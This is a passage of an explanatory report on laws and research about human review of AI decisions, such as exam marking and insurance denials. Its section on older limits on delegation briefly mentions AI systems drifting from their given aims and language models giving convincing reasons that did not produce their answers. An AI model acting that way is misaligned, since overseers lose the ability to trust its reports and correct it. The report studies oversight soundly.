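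The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

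None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the Annex III uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before its start date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private college could therefore buy a marking system in 2027 and go on using it outside these rules. The exemption may not last long, because suppliers keep replacing the models inside their products, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

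The bigger gap is that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system but doesn't require them to form a view of each case. An examiner with full power to change the marks could approve all 300 without reading the scripts, and the supplier would have done nothing wrong. The college might breach Article 26 if it gave her only an afternoon, since she would hardly have had the "necessary support", but Article 26 doesn't specify how long she should spend on each script.

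The same article contains a much stronger rule for identifying people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on the system's match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The EU chose not to write a similar rule for failing a student.

### Which education tools count as high-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so an institution can't avoid that class by adding a human reviewer. The draft also treats several linked systems as one if together they materially influence a decision, so a supplier can't avoid the class by splitting a marking tool into parts that look harmless on their own.

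A supplier can claim an exemption if the system only does a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment, improves work a person has already finished or detects patterns in past decisions. It can't do so if the system profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal characteristics automatically. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples, including these:

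| High-risk | Exempt or outside the list |
|---|---|
| Proposing grades for work that counts towards a final result | Averaging grades that teachers have already given |
| Evaluating applicants to determine who is eligible | Translating and indexing their documents |
| Recommending which course level a student should enter | Suggesting questions that a teacher could use to assess readiness |
| Watching for cheating during an exam | Checking coursework for plagiarism |

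This is close to the difference between core judgements and the work that supports them. A tool that flags unusual patterns in examiners' marking is also exempt, provided a person investigates those patterns.

Two of the examples are harder to defend. If an invigilator suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm it, the European Commission would exempt the system because it improves "a previously completed human activity". But a suspicion isn't a completed judgement, and the AI's report could easily turn it into an accusation. The plagiarism checker falls outside the list because nobody is monitoring a live test. The same reasoning would probably exclude AI-text detectors too, even though they can harm students like the Australian nurse.

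### Decisions that need a person by definition

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act comes closer to reserving a judgement. An authority may issue a formal decision entirely by machine only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion is a choice between several lawful outcomes, and a margin of judgement is latitude in deciding whether a term such as "suitable" fits the case. The authority therefore may not leave a formula to decide whether a candidate is suitable for a post, though a formula can calculate a fee.

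German courts have long treated the marking of exams as a matter with such a margin, so the section fits this subject unusually well. It doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is. But it applies only to public authorities, and the German states, which run most public universities, have their own procedure acts. The word "entirely" also weakens it, because the section doesn't specify what an official has to do for a decision to stop being fully automated.

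In one Australian case, the requirement for a human decision worked against the person affected. In 2014, a tax officer entered details into a system that generated a letter to a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich. The letter appeared to say that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later said it had never agreed to waive the remaining interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges held that a decision normally requires somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The officer hadn't reached the conclusion stated in the letter, so they found that there was no decision to waive the interest.

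The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought that the legal meaning of "decision" had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions, and that it would be unfair to let an agency disown a letter that looked in every way like its decision. The fairness argument seems right. If a judgement needs a human mind and an institution leaves the human out, the institution should bear the consequences, not the person who believed its letter. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own. That gives people a decision they can rely on and someone to appeal against, but it doesn't require the official to have thought about the case.

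Judges are the clearest example of people whose job is to exercise judgement. Guidance for judges in England and Wales lets them use AI for tasks such as summarising text, but holds them personally responsible for anything produced in their name and advises against using AI for legal analysis. The AI Act lists as high-risk those systems that help courts research and interpret the facts and the law. Its preamble adds that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". The preamble guides interpretation but isn't an operative rule, so the duty suppliers will face is again to make oversight possible.

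### Decisions for a licensed professional

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, specifies the profession of the person who must decide. When a health insurer uses software to review whether treatment is medically necessary, the software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

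The competence requirement is the useful part of the law because a claims clerk's signature can't satisfy it, and a professional who signs carelessly may risk losing a licence. Museums and journals have nothing equivalent, because nobody licenses connoisseurs or peer reviewers.

The law also lets insurers approve treatment automatically, since it follows the rule that AI may advance a case but never reject it. It therefore does nothing about unnecessary treatment. It also doesn't set a minimum time for considering a refusal.

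### Canada's graded duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments that use a system to make or support administrative decisions. Before using the system, the department completes a questionnaire that assigns it one of four levels:

| Level | Likely effects | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, brief and reversible | No |
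| II | Moderate impact, short-term and probably reversible | No |
| III | High impact, lasting and hard to reverse | Yes |
| IV | Very high impact, permanent | Yes |

The higher levels also require fuller explanations and more scrutiny of the system itself. This is a sensible use of officials' time, since not every small decision needs a person. But a department scores its own system, which gives it a reason to prefer level II to level III. Because the levels measure the harm a decision might do, a judgement central to an institution's work could still score low.

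American states are adopting similar tools for government AI, including impact assessments and human review requirements. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that such rules can treat a person's presence as if it were judgement. They may require that an official be able to intervene, but not that the official be in a position to notice a mistake. Canada's level III would have the same problem if a department gave its officials hundreds of recommendations a day.

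### Older limits on delegation

Legislatures delegated decisions to bodies that knew more than they did long before computers existed. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Nicholas Caputo of the University of Oxford examines how American law controls government agencies and asks which of its methods might work for AI. Like AI systems, agencies often do work whose substance their overseers can't judge, and they may drift from the aims they were given. Caputo focuses mainly on AI that helps govern AI, such as a system that proposes safety thresholds, but several of the legal doctrines also suit other institutions.

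When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. DOGE's question to ChatGPT about DEI would be a poor example of such a principle, since nobody had defined the term. The requirement is a loose limit in American law, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only in 1935. An institution can be stricter with itself. If its staff can't write down the criterion clearly enough for two colleagues to apply it the same way, they haven't yet decided what they are delegating.

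Congress must explicitly delegate decisions on "major questions". A university senate could apply the same rule by requiring its own vote before anyone used AI to decide degree classes. Otherwise a department might start by using AI for feedback, then let it propose marks, and end up approving them unread, without anybody having chosen that result.

Courts also check how an agency decided, even when they can't tell whether it decided well. They ask whether it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, not justifications invented afterwards. American lawyers call this "hard look" review. It is hard to apply to AI, because a language model can write a convincing reason that had no part in producing its answer. Caputo suggests that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings or its written reasoning might eventually give a better guarantee that the reasons are real than we get from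 human agencies. Until they do, a reason that an examiner can check against the script is worth more than the model's account of how it reached the mark.

Before adopting a new rule, agencies must also give the people it affects a chance to comment. A university could ask its students before changing how it marks. Caputo argues, in part, that the people affected know things the agency doesn't, and students probably know which feedback they would trust.

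The analogy fails when someone has to answer for a decision. An agency has a head who can testify, and a court can order it to reconsider. Since the *Carltona* case of 1943, English law has allowed officials to decide in a minister's name because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. If an official hands the judgement to software, the minister still answers for it, but no person in the chain has considered the case.

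### What these rules miss

California's law and Canada's directive hardly touch universities, journals or museums. The others reach some of their judgements, and the table shows roughly when they would require human involvement:

| Rule | Exam mark | Rejected research paper | Attribution of an old master |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the mark matters enough and no exception applies | Perhaps, if rejection affects the author seriously enough | No |
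| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Usually only if the student asks | Perhaps, if the author asks | No |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Someone must be able to oversee the system | No | No |
| Germany, section 35a | Yes, if it forms part of a public authority's formal decision | Hardly ever | No |

Data protection law doesn't apply to the attribution of a Rubens painting because it covers only information about living people. Annex III of the EU AI Act is an exhaustive list of high-risk uses, and it doesn't include attributing art or reviewing papers. A museum could therefore let a classifier rewrite all its labels without breaking these rules.

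Even for exam marks, the law protects the student and not the people who rely on the result. The European Commission justifies the high-risk class for education by citing students' careers, their right to education and the danger of discrimination. Those are good reasons, but they don't cover a mark that is too high. Neither the student nor the university has a reason to contest it, and the employer or patient who later depends on the student's competence has no right to human intervention under any of these laws.

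Under the GDPR, students can agree to let a machine decide their marks. Their consent may be enough to protect their own interests, but an employer who relies on the degree as an examiner's judgment has not agreed to this. The employer might have a claim if the university said that examiners had read every script when they hadn't, but that claim would be much harder to make if the university said nothing about how it marks.

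Ofqual's rule against using AI as a sole marker is one of the few that the people affected can't waive. It is a condition on the qualification, so the regulator can enforce it even when every candidate is satisfied with their grades.

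## Why a human signature may not be a human judgement

Examiners sometimes sign off a machine's mark without checking it, out of carelessness, but those who try to check it often fail too. Seeing the proposed mark shifts their own towards it, or they trust the machine over the evidence in front of them. They may also have too little time, something to lose by disagreeing, or no access to the facts they need.

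### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or verdict on a later judgement. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

A mark from a good AI system is much more informative than a number from a wheel, so it is sensible to give it some weight. The pull towards the mark does harm when the script shows that the mark is wrong.

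### The Greek teacher experiment

The standard reassurance about AI is that a human will check its work, as the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou describes in Monash University's *AI blind spot*. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this on 1,339 Greek teachers.

Each teacher saw an exercise with five answers and a list stating which answers were right. Work with four right answers deserved 8 out of 10, and work with one deserved 2. Either way, the exercise came with a mark of 5. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given this mark and others that an AI grading system had, choosing at random. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The proposed mark was always three points out, and this is how much of that error remained on average:

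| Work deserved | Who supposedly gave the 5 | Error left, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 was too harsh) | Colleague | 1.38 |
| 8 (the 5 was too harsh) | AI | 1.58 |
| 2 (the 5 was too generous) | Colleague | 1.93 |
| 2 (the 5 was too generous) | AI | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought AI had given the mark. The difference was 22% after adjusting for the teachers' age, experience and other characteristics, and about 14% in the raw averages. When the mark was too generous, whether they thought AI had given it made no measurable difference.

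When a suggested mark was too low, teachers left 46% of the error uncorrected if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, although the list in front of them made the right mark easy to work out. The AI label raised this to 53%. The label matters less than how much error remained under either one. This looks like strong anchoring, but no group marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how far out the teachers would have been by themselves. Some commented that they take illness or family circumstances into account, which might explain deliberately giving 4 for work worth 2, but not giving less than 8 for work worth 8.

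Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let a harsh AI mark stand when they thought the system was competent. This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because the teachers rated the marker's competence only after entering their own mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a colleague.

Vignette studies, which use invented cases, are good at isolating a cause. The work and the proposed mark were identical, so only the label or chance can explain the difference. The participants were also practising teachers, with about 20 years' experience on average. But each re-marked only one exercise, with no real student involved, in return for a 50-cent donation to charity. Teachers might take more care when the mark affects a real pupil, or become less careful by the last of 200 scripts.

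The proposed mark was also wrong every time, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would change a correct mark to a wrong one, or whether grades get better or worse overall when teachers review marks proposed by AI. The 5 came without an AI explanation. A current model would give one, which might expose the mistake or make it more persuasive.

### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

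Anchoring occurs with any first number, whoever supplied it, whereas automation bias concerns only a machine's output. The extra error under the AI label is a mild case of automation bias.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%. Expertise gave them some protection, but wrong suggestions still misled many of them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by researchers who have run similar studies in other safety-critical work since 2020, reports the same tendency to be misled.

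As AI becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes mistakes that leave no obvious trace, so nothing prompts the user to check. Suppose AI marks 300 scripts and gets six badly wrong. An examiner who checks every script carefully will find nothing wrong 49 times out of 50, and her attention will very likely drift.

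Two researchers at the Wharton business school have a name for what may happen next. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding both their intuition and their own reasoning. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. A classic puzzle of this type says that a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asks what the ball costs. (It costs 5 cents, though most people think of 10.)

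Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

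"Surrender" is a loaded word for this, because following a source that is usually right can be reasonable for somebody who wants answers to puzzles. On those figures, people would gain on average from any assistant that was right more than 37.5% of the time, since 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. But a reviewer who simply follows the assistant defeats the purpose of the review, because her signature is supposed to add a second opinion. The participants weren't professionals judging work in their own field, however, and an examiner may well be harder to sway on an essay than a member of the public is on a riddle.

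### When people trust AI too little

Other experiments show people rejecting good advice from machines. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even if they had also seen it forecast better than a person. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* describes medical teachers who classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, though it may mean that the AI was better at the task. Either way, the teachers would have done better to accept the AI's answer more often.

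People can distrust AI in general and still defer to it in a particular case. The Greek teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade, but they corrected a harsh grading error less when they thought AI had made it. An institution therefore can't assume that sceptical staff will be good reviewers. Reviewers have to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and neither general trust nor general suspicion helps much with that.

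### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. Most of the AI in those experiments was older and made predictions rather than writing text.

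The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, combining 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a decent improvement. But they did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. That second estimate uses only 171 of the comparisons, because most experiments had no AI-only condition.

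Both results could hold for one exam board. Its examiners might mark more accurately with AI than they did before, but less accurately than the AI would alone. The board might still have good reasons to keep the examiners, since somebody has to answer for the marks, but it couldn't claim that their review made the marks more accurate than the AI's own.

These averages don't predict how any particular review will go. Results varied widely between experiments, which covered creative work as well as decisions. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues present this as a pattern to test, since those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

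The researchers' own method is also an example of the problem. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They take full responsibility for the result, including a great deal of work that no person has checked. They are open about this and say that larger independent audits are needed.

An institution also cannot rely on its staff to tell it whether AI helps. AI Frontiers cites an experiment in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The experiment used tools from early 2025, which are long out of date, so the slowdown may have gone, but the developers' mistake about their own performance is a reason to measure the effect of AI directly.

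### Ninety seconds per case

If a proper assessment takes 15 minutes, an examiner can complete 30 in a 7.5-hour working day without a break. An examiner who signs 300 cases in a day has an average of 90 seconds for each. She would need ten days to assess them all properly.

If she divided the day unevenly and gave most scripts a one-minute glance, she would have time to read only ten of the 300 in full (10 × 15 + 290 × 1 = 440 minutes). That might be enough if she knew which ten needed a full reading, but she would have to work that out from the glances.

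The calculation assumes that checking a judgement takes as long as making it, which isn't always true. A librarian can confirm in seconds that a page contains a particular passage, but an examiner has to read an essay to know whether it deserves 62. As Williamson points out in her paper for Ofqual, a full human review of AI's marks therefore removes the efficiency gain that made AI marking attractive. If a university reports that examiners reviewed every mark and that marking now takes a fifth of the time, it should be able to explain what examiners stopped doing, which could be typing out feedback or reading the essays.

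American health insurers face the same question. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a committee at UnitedHealthcare that approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization" in 2021. Members had heard that a doctor or nurse would still verify the evidence, and that the software had cut the average review by six to ten minutes in tests. Reviews could have become shorter because the software found the relevant page of a medical record faster or because reviewers thought less, and the time saved does not show which.

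Some alleged reviews are too short for the reviewer to exercise any judgement. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, patients suing the insurer Cigna say that a system called PxDx let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is fighting the case. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients asked a court on 30 October to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members. If the allegation is true, the doctors' skill made no difference, because nobody can read a medical record in a second.

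### nH Predict and the 1% target

Incentives can make a review ineffective even when the reviewers are skilled and see the problem. An algorithm called nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients to estimate the length of stay and a discharge date. The algorithm belongs to naviHealth, which manages such care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public insurance for people over 65. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

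Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying, although she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom alone. More than a year later, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

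At naviHealth, case managers could approve care, but on paper only a physician could refuse it, a safeguard that California has since written into law. The pressure to match the algorithm's predictions fell on the case managers, who decided whether to press for a longer stay or recommend a refusal. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that the company aimed to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days in 2022, and tightened the target to less than 1% for 2023.

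The target allowed a 1% margin across all of a manager's patients, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for 101. One manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm predicted 17 days for one of them. If it had predicted 17 days for all 27, the margin would have been about four and a half days in total. One patient who needed another week would have put the manager over the target, unless others left earlier than predicted.

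Former case managers said they could lose their jobs for missing the target. The company fired one of them, Amber Lynch, for missing her goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Supervisors asked why patients had stayed past the predicted date, so a manager could avoid questions by following the prediction. Even without a target, many institutions create a weaker version of this incentive by requiring a written reason only from staff who overrule the system.

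The physicians who made the final decision may have lacked information. When staff complained that one of them kept overturning recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it wasn't aware of the complaint and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

UnitedHealth Group rejects the whole account. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians refuse care, after looking at the individual patient and without relying on nH Predict. The company told STAT that the target drew on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. But it accepts that staff use the algorithm to help decide when to review a case. This gives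 the prediction some influence even if physicians decide independently, because a patient whose case is reviewed on day 17 can lose her funding sooner than one whose case is reviewed on day 30.

Patients and their families sued in 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that patients who appealed refusals got 90% of them reversed. It calls this the algorithm's error rate, and newspapers and social media have often repeated the number. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to refusals that nobody challenged. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but its source is a study of a different kind of health insurance.

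PALTmed (2026) gives better figures for requests to enter a nursing home, summarising a federal inspector's review of 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. So out of every 100 refusals, about 17 were reversed and 82 were never appealed. This shows that a qualified person's refusal can be a poor guide to what the same insurer will decide on appeal. The figures aren't evidence about nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says its staff had stopped using it for admission requests a year earlier.

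In 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The main question left is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff, and about its internal AI Review Board (*Order*, 2026). The case should be ready for trial around December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

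### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Uber had set the car's emergency braking to switch off when the computer was driving, and had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators concluded that she had been watching her phone, but Uber had asked one person to watch the road for hours while almost nothing went wrong, which people are notoriously bad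 at.

An examiner with 90 seconds per script is in a worse position than Vasquez, because even full attention wouldn't be enough. Lawyers who cite AI-invented cases in court papers have much less excuse, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a database of more than 1,400 cases in three years in which courts dealt with AI errors, some made by people representing themselves. One Alabama lawyer promised that it wouldn't happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. It is fair to blame him, but his example suggests that the threat of punishment won't reliably make people check, even when checking is easy.

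### Green on rules that legitimise bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they can do harm. In his account, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors, but requiring oversight still makes a faulty or controversial system look safe enough to adopt. When the system hurts somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the problem.

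The nH Predict case fits the last two steps fairly well. UnitedHealth's main answer to the charge that an algorithm cut off care is that a physician made each decision. This is a complete answer if the physicians really assessed each patient, but if they didn't, their involvement has made the system harder to challenge.

Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and that the proposed oversight works, before asking the public to accept it. The demand for evidence that oversight works is reasonable, but the first requirement is too strong as a general rule. The Greek teachers were poor reviewers, yet they removed about half of a harsh error even when they thought AI had made it, and a student would much prefer that partial correction to none.

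### When flawed review is better than none

Whether poor review helps depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many right answers she spoils. Suppose she corrects 40% of AI's wrong marks and wrongly changes 2% of its right ones. For 300 scripts, the results would be:

| | AI gets 30 wrong | AI gets 6 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks she corrects | 12 | 2.4 |
| Right marks she spoils | 5.4 | 5.9 |
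| Wrong marks after review | 23.4 | 9.5 |

With the weaker AI, her review is clearly worth having. With the better AI, the same reviewer leaves more wrong marks than she started with. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

(AI's error rate) × (share of errors corrected) > (1 − AI's error rate) × (share of right answers spoiled)

Review that helped an institution one year could therefore harm it a few years later, even if its reviewers got no worse. The formula counts every error equally, so review might still be worthwhile if the reviewer mainly caught the most serious errors, such as a mark of zero for a script that the scanner had missed.

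She is most likely to improve the result if she is better at the task than the AI, as in the experiments where people and AI did better together, or if she knows something it doesn't, such as that a page of the script is missing. She also needs enough time to use that knowledge and no reason to fear disagreeing. These conditions can change. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warning people about AI's errors reduced the influence of its biases on them in medical scenarios.

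The claim that flawed review is better than none also assumes that the institution would use the system even without review. Green worries that it often wouldn't. If a university would never let AI mark unsupervised, but buys a marking system because examiners will sign the results, the fair comparison is between AI marking with examiners' signatures and examiners marking by themselves.

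## How to keep a named person accountable

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that whoever signs off on a decision needs evidence, time and the power to act. An examiner named as responsible for 300 marks, for example, may not have time to read 300 scripts. An institution that wants her to answer for the marks has to give her all three, then check that she uses them. Most ways of doing this take staff time, so it makes sense to keep the most time-consuming ones for core judgements.

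### One name for the decision, another for the system

Each decision needs one accountable person, even when a committee makes it. If five people sign, each can assume another has read the file.

The AI system needs a separate owner. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the usual chain of authority fails under machine learning. Managers normally give rules to front-line staff, who apply them and use discretion where the rules are unclear. With machine learning, managers instead give objectives to developers, who may not know the business, and the system derives its own rules from data. Managers may state the objectives too vaguely, and auditors may be unable to read the resulting rules.

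An examiner can answer for the mark she gave, but she can't fix problems with the system itself. Somebody else has to answer for choosing a system that misreads handwriting, or for not telling her that the supplier had replaced the model. That person, the system's owner, should test it, tell its users about its limits and be able to switch it off.

Australia and the UK name people for such duties in different ways. Since September 2024, Australian government policy has required most federal agencies to name accountable officials for AI, who make sure the agency follows the policy and report new high-risk uses. A December 2025 revision added a requirement to name an owner for each AI use it covers. Naming people takes little effort and lets staff know whom to ask, but the policy sets no personal penalty for an official whose system fails.

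The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is much stricter. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. When the bank breaks the rules in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager only if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't made sure the main supplier was ready.

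A university that accepted a vendor's accuracy figures without testing them would make a similar mistake. The "reasonable steps" standard also protects people from becoming a moral crumple zone, because regulators judge them on what they could control. However, the regime creates a lot of paperwork for banks, and regulators have punished few managers under it. In a 2020 evaluation by the banking regulator, nearly all the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator that it hadn't.

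In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task with an unreliable automated aid. Students who expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors than those who didn't. A university can apply this by telling examiners before they start that somebody will ask them to explain a few of their marks.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

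To reduce anchoring, an institution can have people record their own view first. Experiments suggest that this makes them more independent, but not necessarily more accurate.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's answers to 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise the diagnosis.

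Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing that the AI disagreed, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion about it. The AI was better at the task than the radiologists, so the other group benefited from following it more closely, but only slightly, because they also followed its mistakes. Judging first took no longer overall. The study was small and used unusually difficult images, but its participants were experts doing their normal kind of work.

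In a larger trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a version of GPT-4, now a very old model, either before or after working through a case themselves. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. The second group had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's answer, and the AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine percentage points higher than those who saw it second.

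Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer may reduce accuracy where the AI is better than they are. The stronger reason for asking is that it leaves evidence. An examiner who wrote "58, because the second half doesn't answer the question" before she saw the AI's mark of 64 can show an appeal panel that she formed a view. Without such a note, neither she nor the panel can easily tell whether the final mark was hers.

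Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. They had told it to analyse each case independently, but the doctors pasted their own answers in with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt contained them, and 3% when it didn't. A second opinion that copies the first adds nothing, so an institution should give the AI the script without the examiner's mark.

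The first record should also let people say they are unsure. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% with it. When money depended on being right, participants with advice declined 7% of the time. An examiner who would otherwise refer a strange script to a colleague might therefore accept the AI's mark if she sees it first.

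She also needs time for the second look. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts, on average, gave an AI's estimate about half the weight when revising their own, whether it would make theirs better or worse. They seemed to give it more weight under time pressure. Equal weighting is sensible when both estimates are equally good, but it only partly corrects a bad estimate from the AI.

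### Marking in parallel

People and AI can also judge separately, with a third marker settling large disagreements. As Williamson notes, this avoids the anchoring that can occur when a person reviews every AI mark, and it can reveal examiners who need more training.

Suppose each of 300 scripts takes 15 minutes to mark, and the examiner and the AI differ widely on a fifth of them:

| Arrangement | Examiners' time |
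|---|---|
| One examiner | 75 hours |
| One examiner and AI, with another examiner marking the disputed fifth | 90 hours |
| Two examiners for every script | 150 hours |

Parallel marking is therefore a quicker form of double marking, but a university that currently uses one examiner would spend more time on marking than it does now. It also misses any error that the examiner and the AI both make.

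Ideally, the third marker should mark the script without seeing either mark or knowing which came from AI, since the Greek teachers treated the same wrong mark differently depending on its label. If the models still tend to give middling marks, as they did in the Cambridge-led test, many of the disputed scripts will be very good or very bad, which is a reasonable use of a third marker's time. But Williamson warns that disagreements may be more common for some groups of students, for example because of the kinds of mistakes they make, so someone has to track whose scripts go to a third marker.

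She adds that an exam board must say who is accountable for the final mark and whether the AI counts as a decision-maker or a checking tool. The simplest rule is that the examiner's mark stands unless the third marker changes it, in which case the third marker is accountable for it. Averaging the AI's mark with the examiner's would produce a mark that neither gave, and the examiner could explain only their own contribution to it.

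### Reasons in the person's own words

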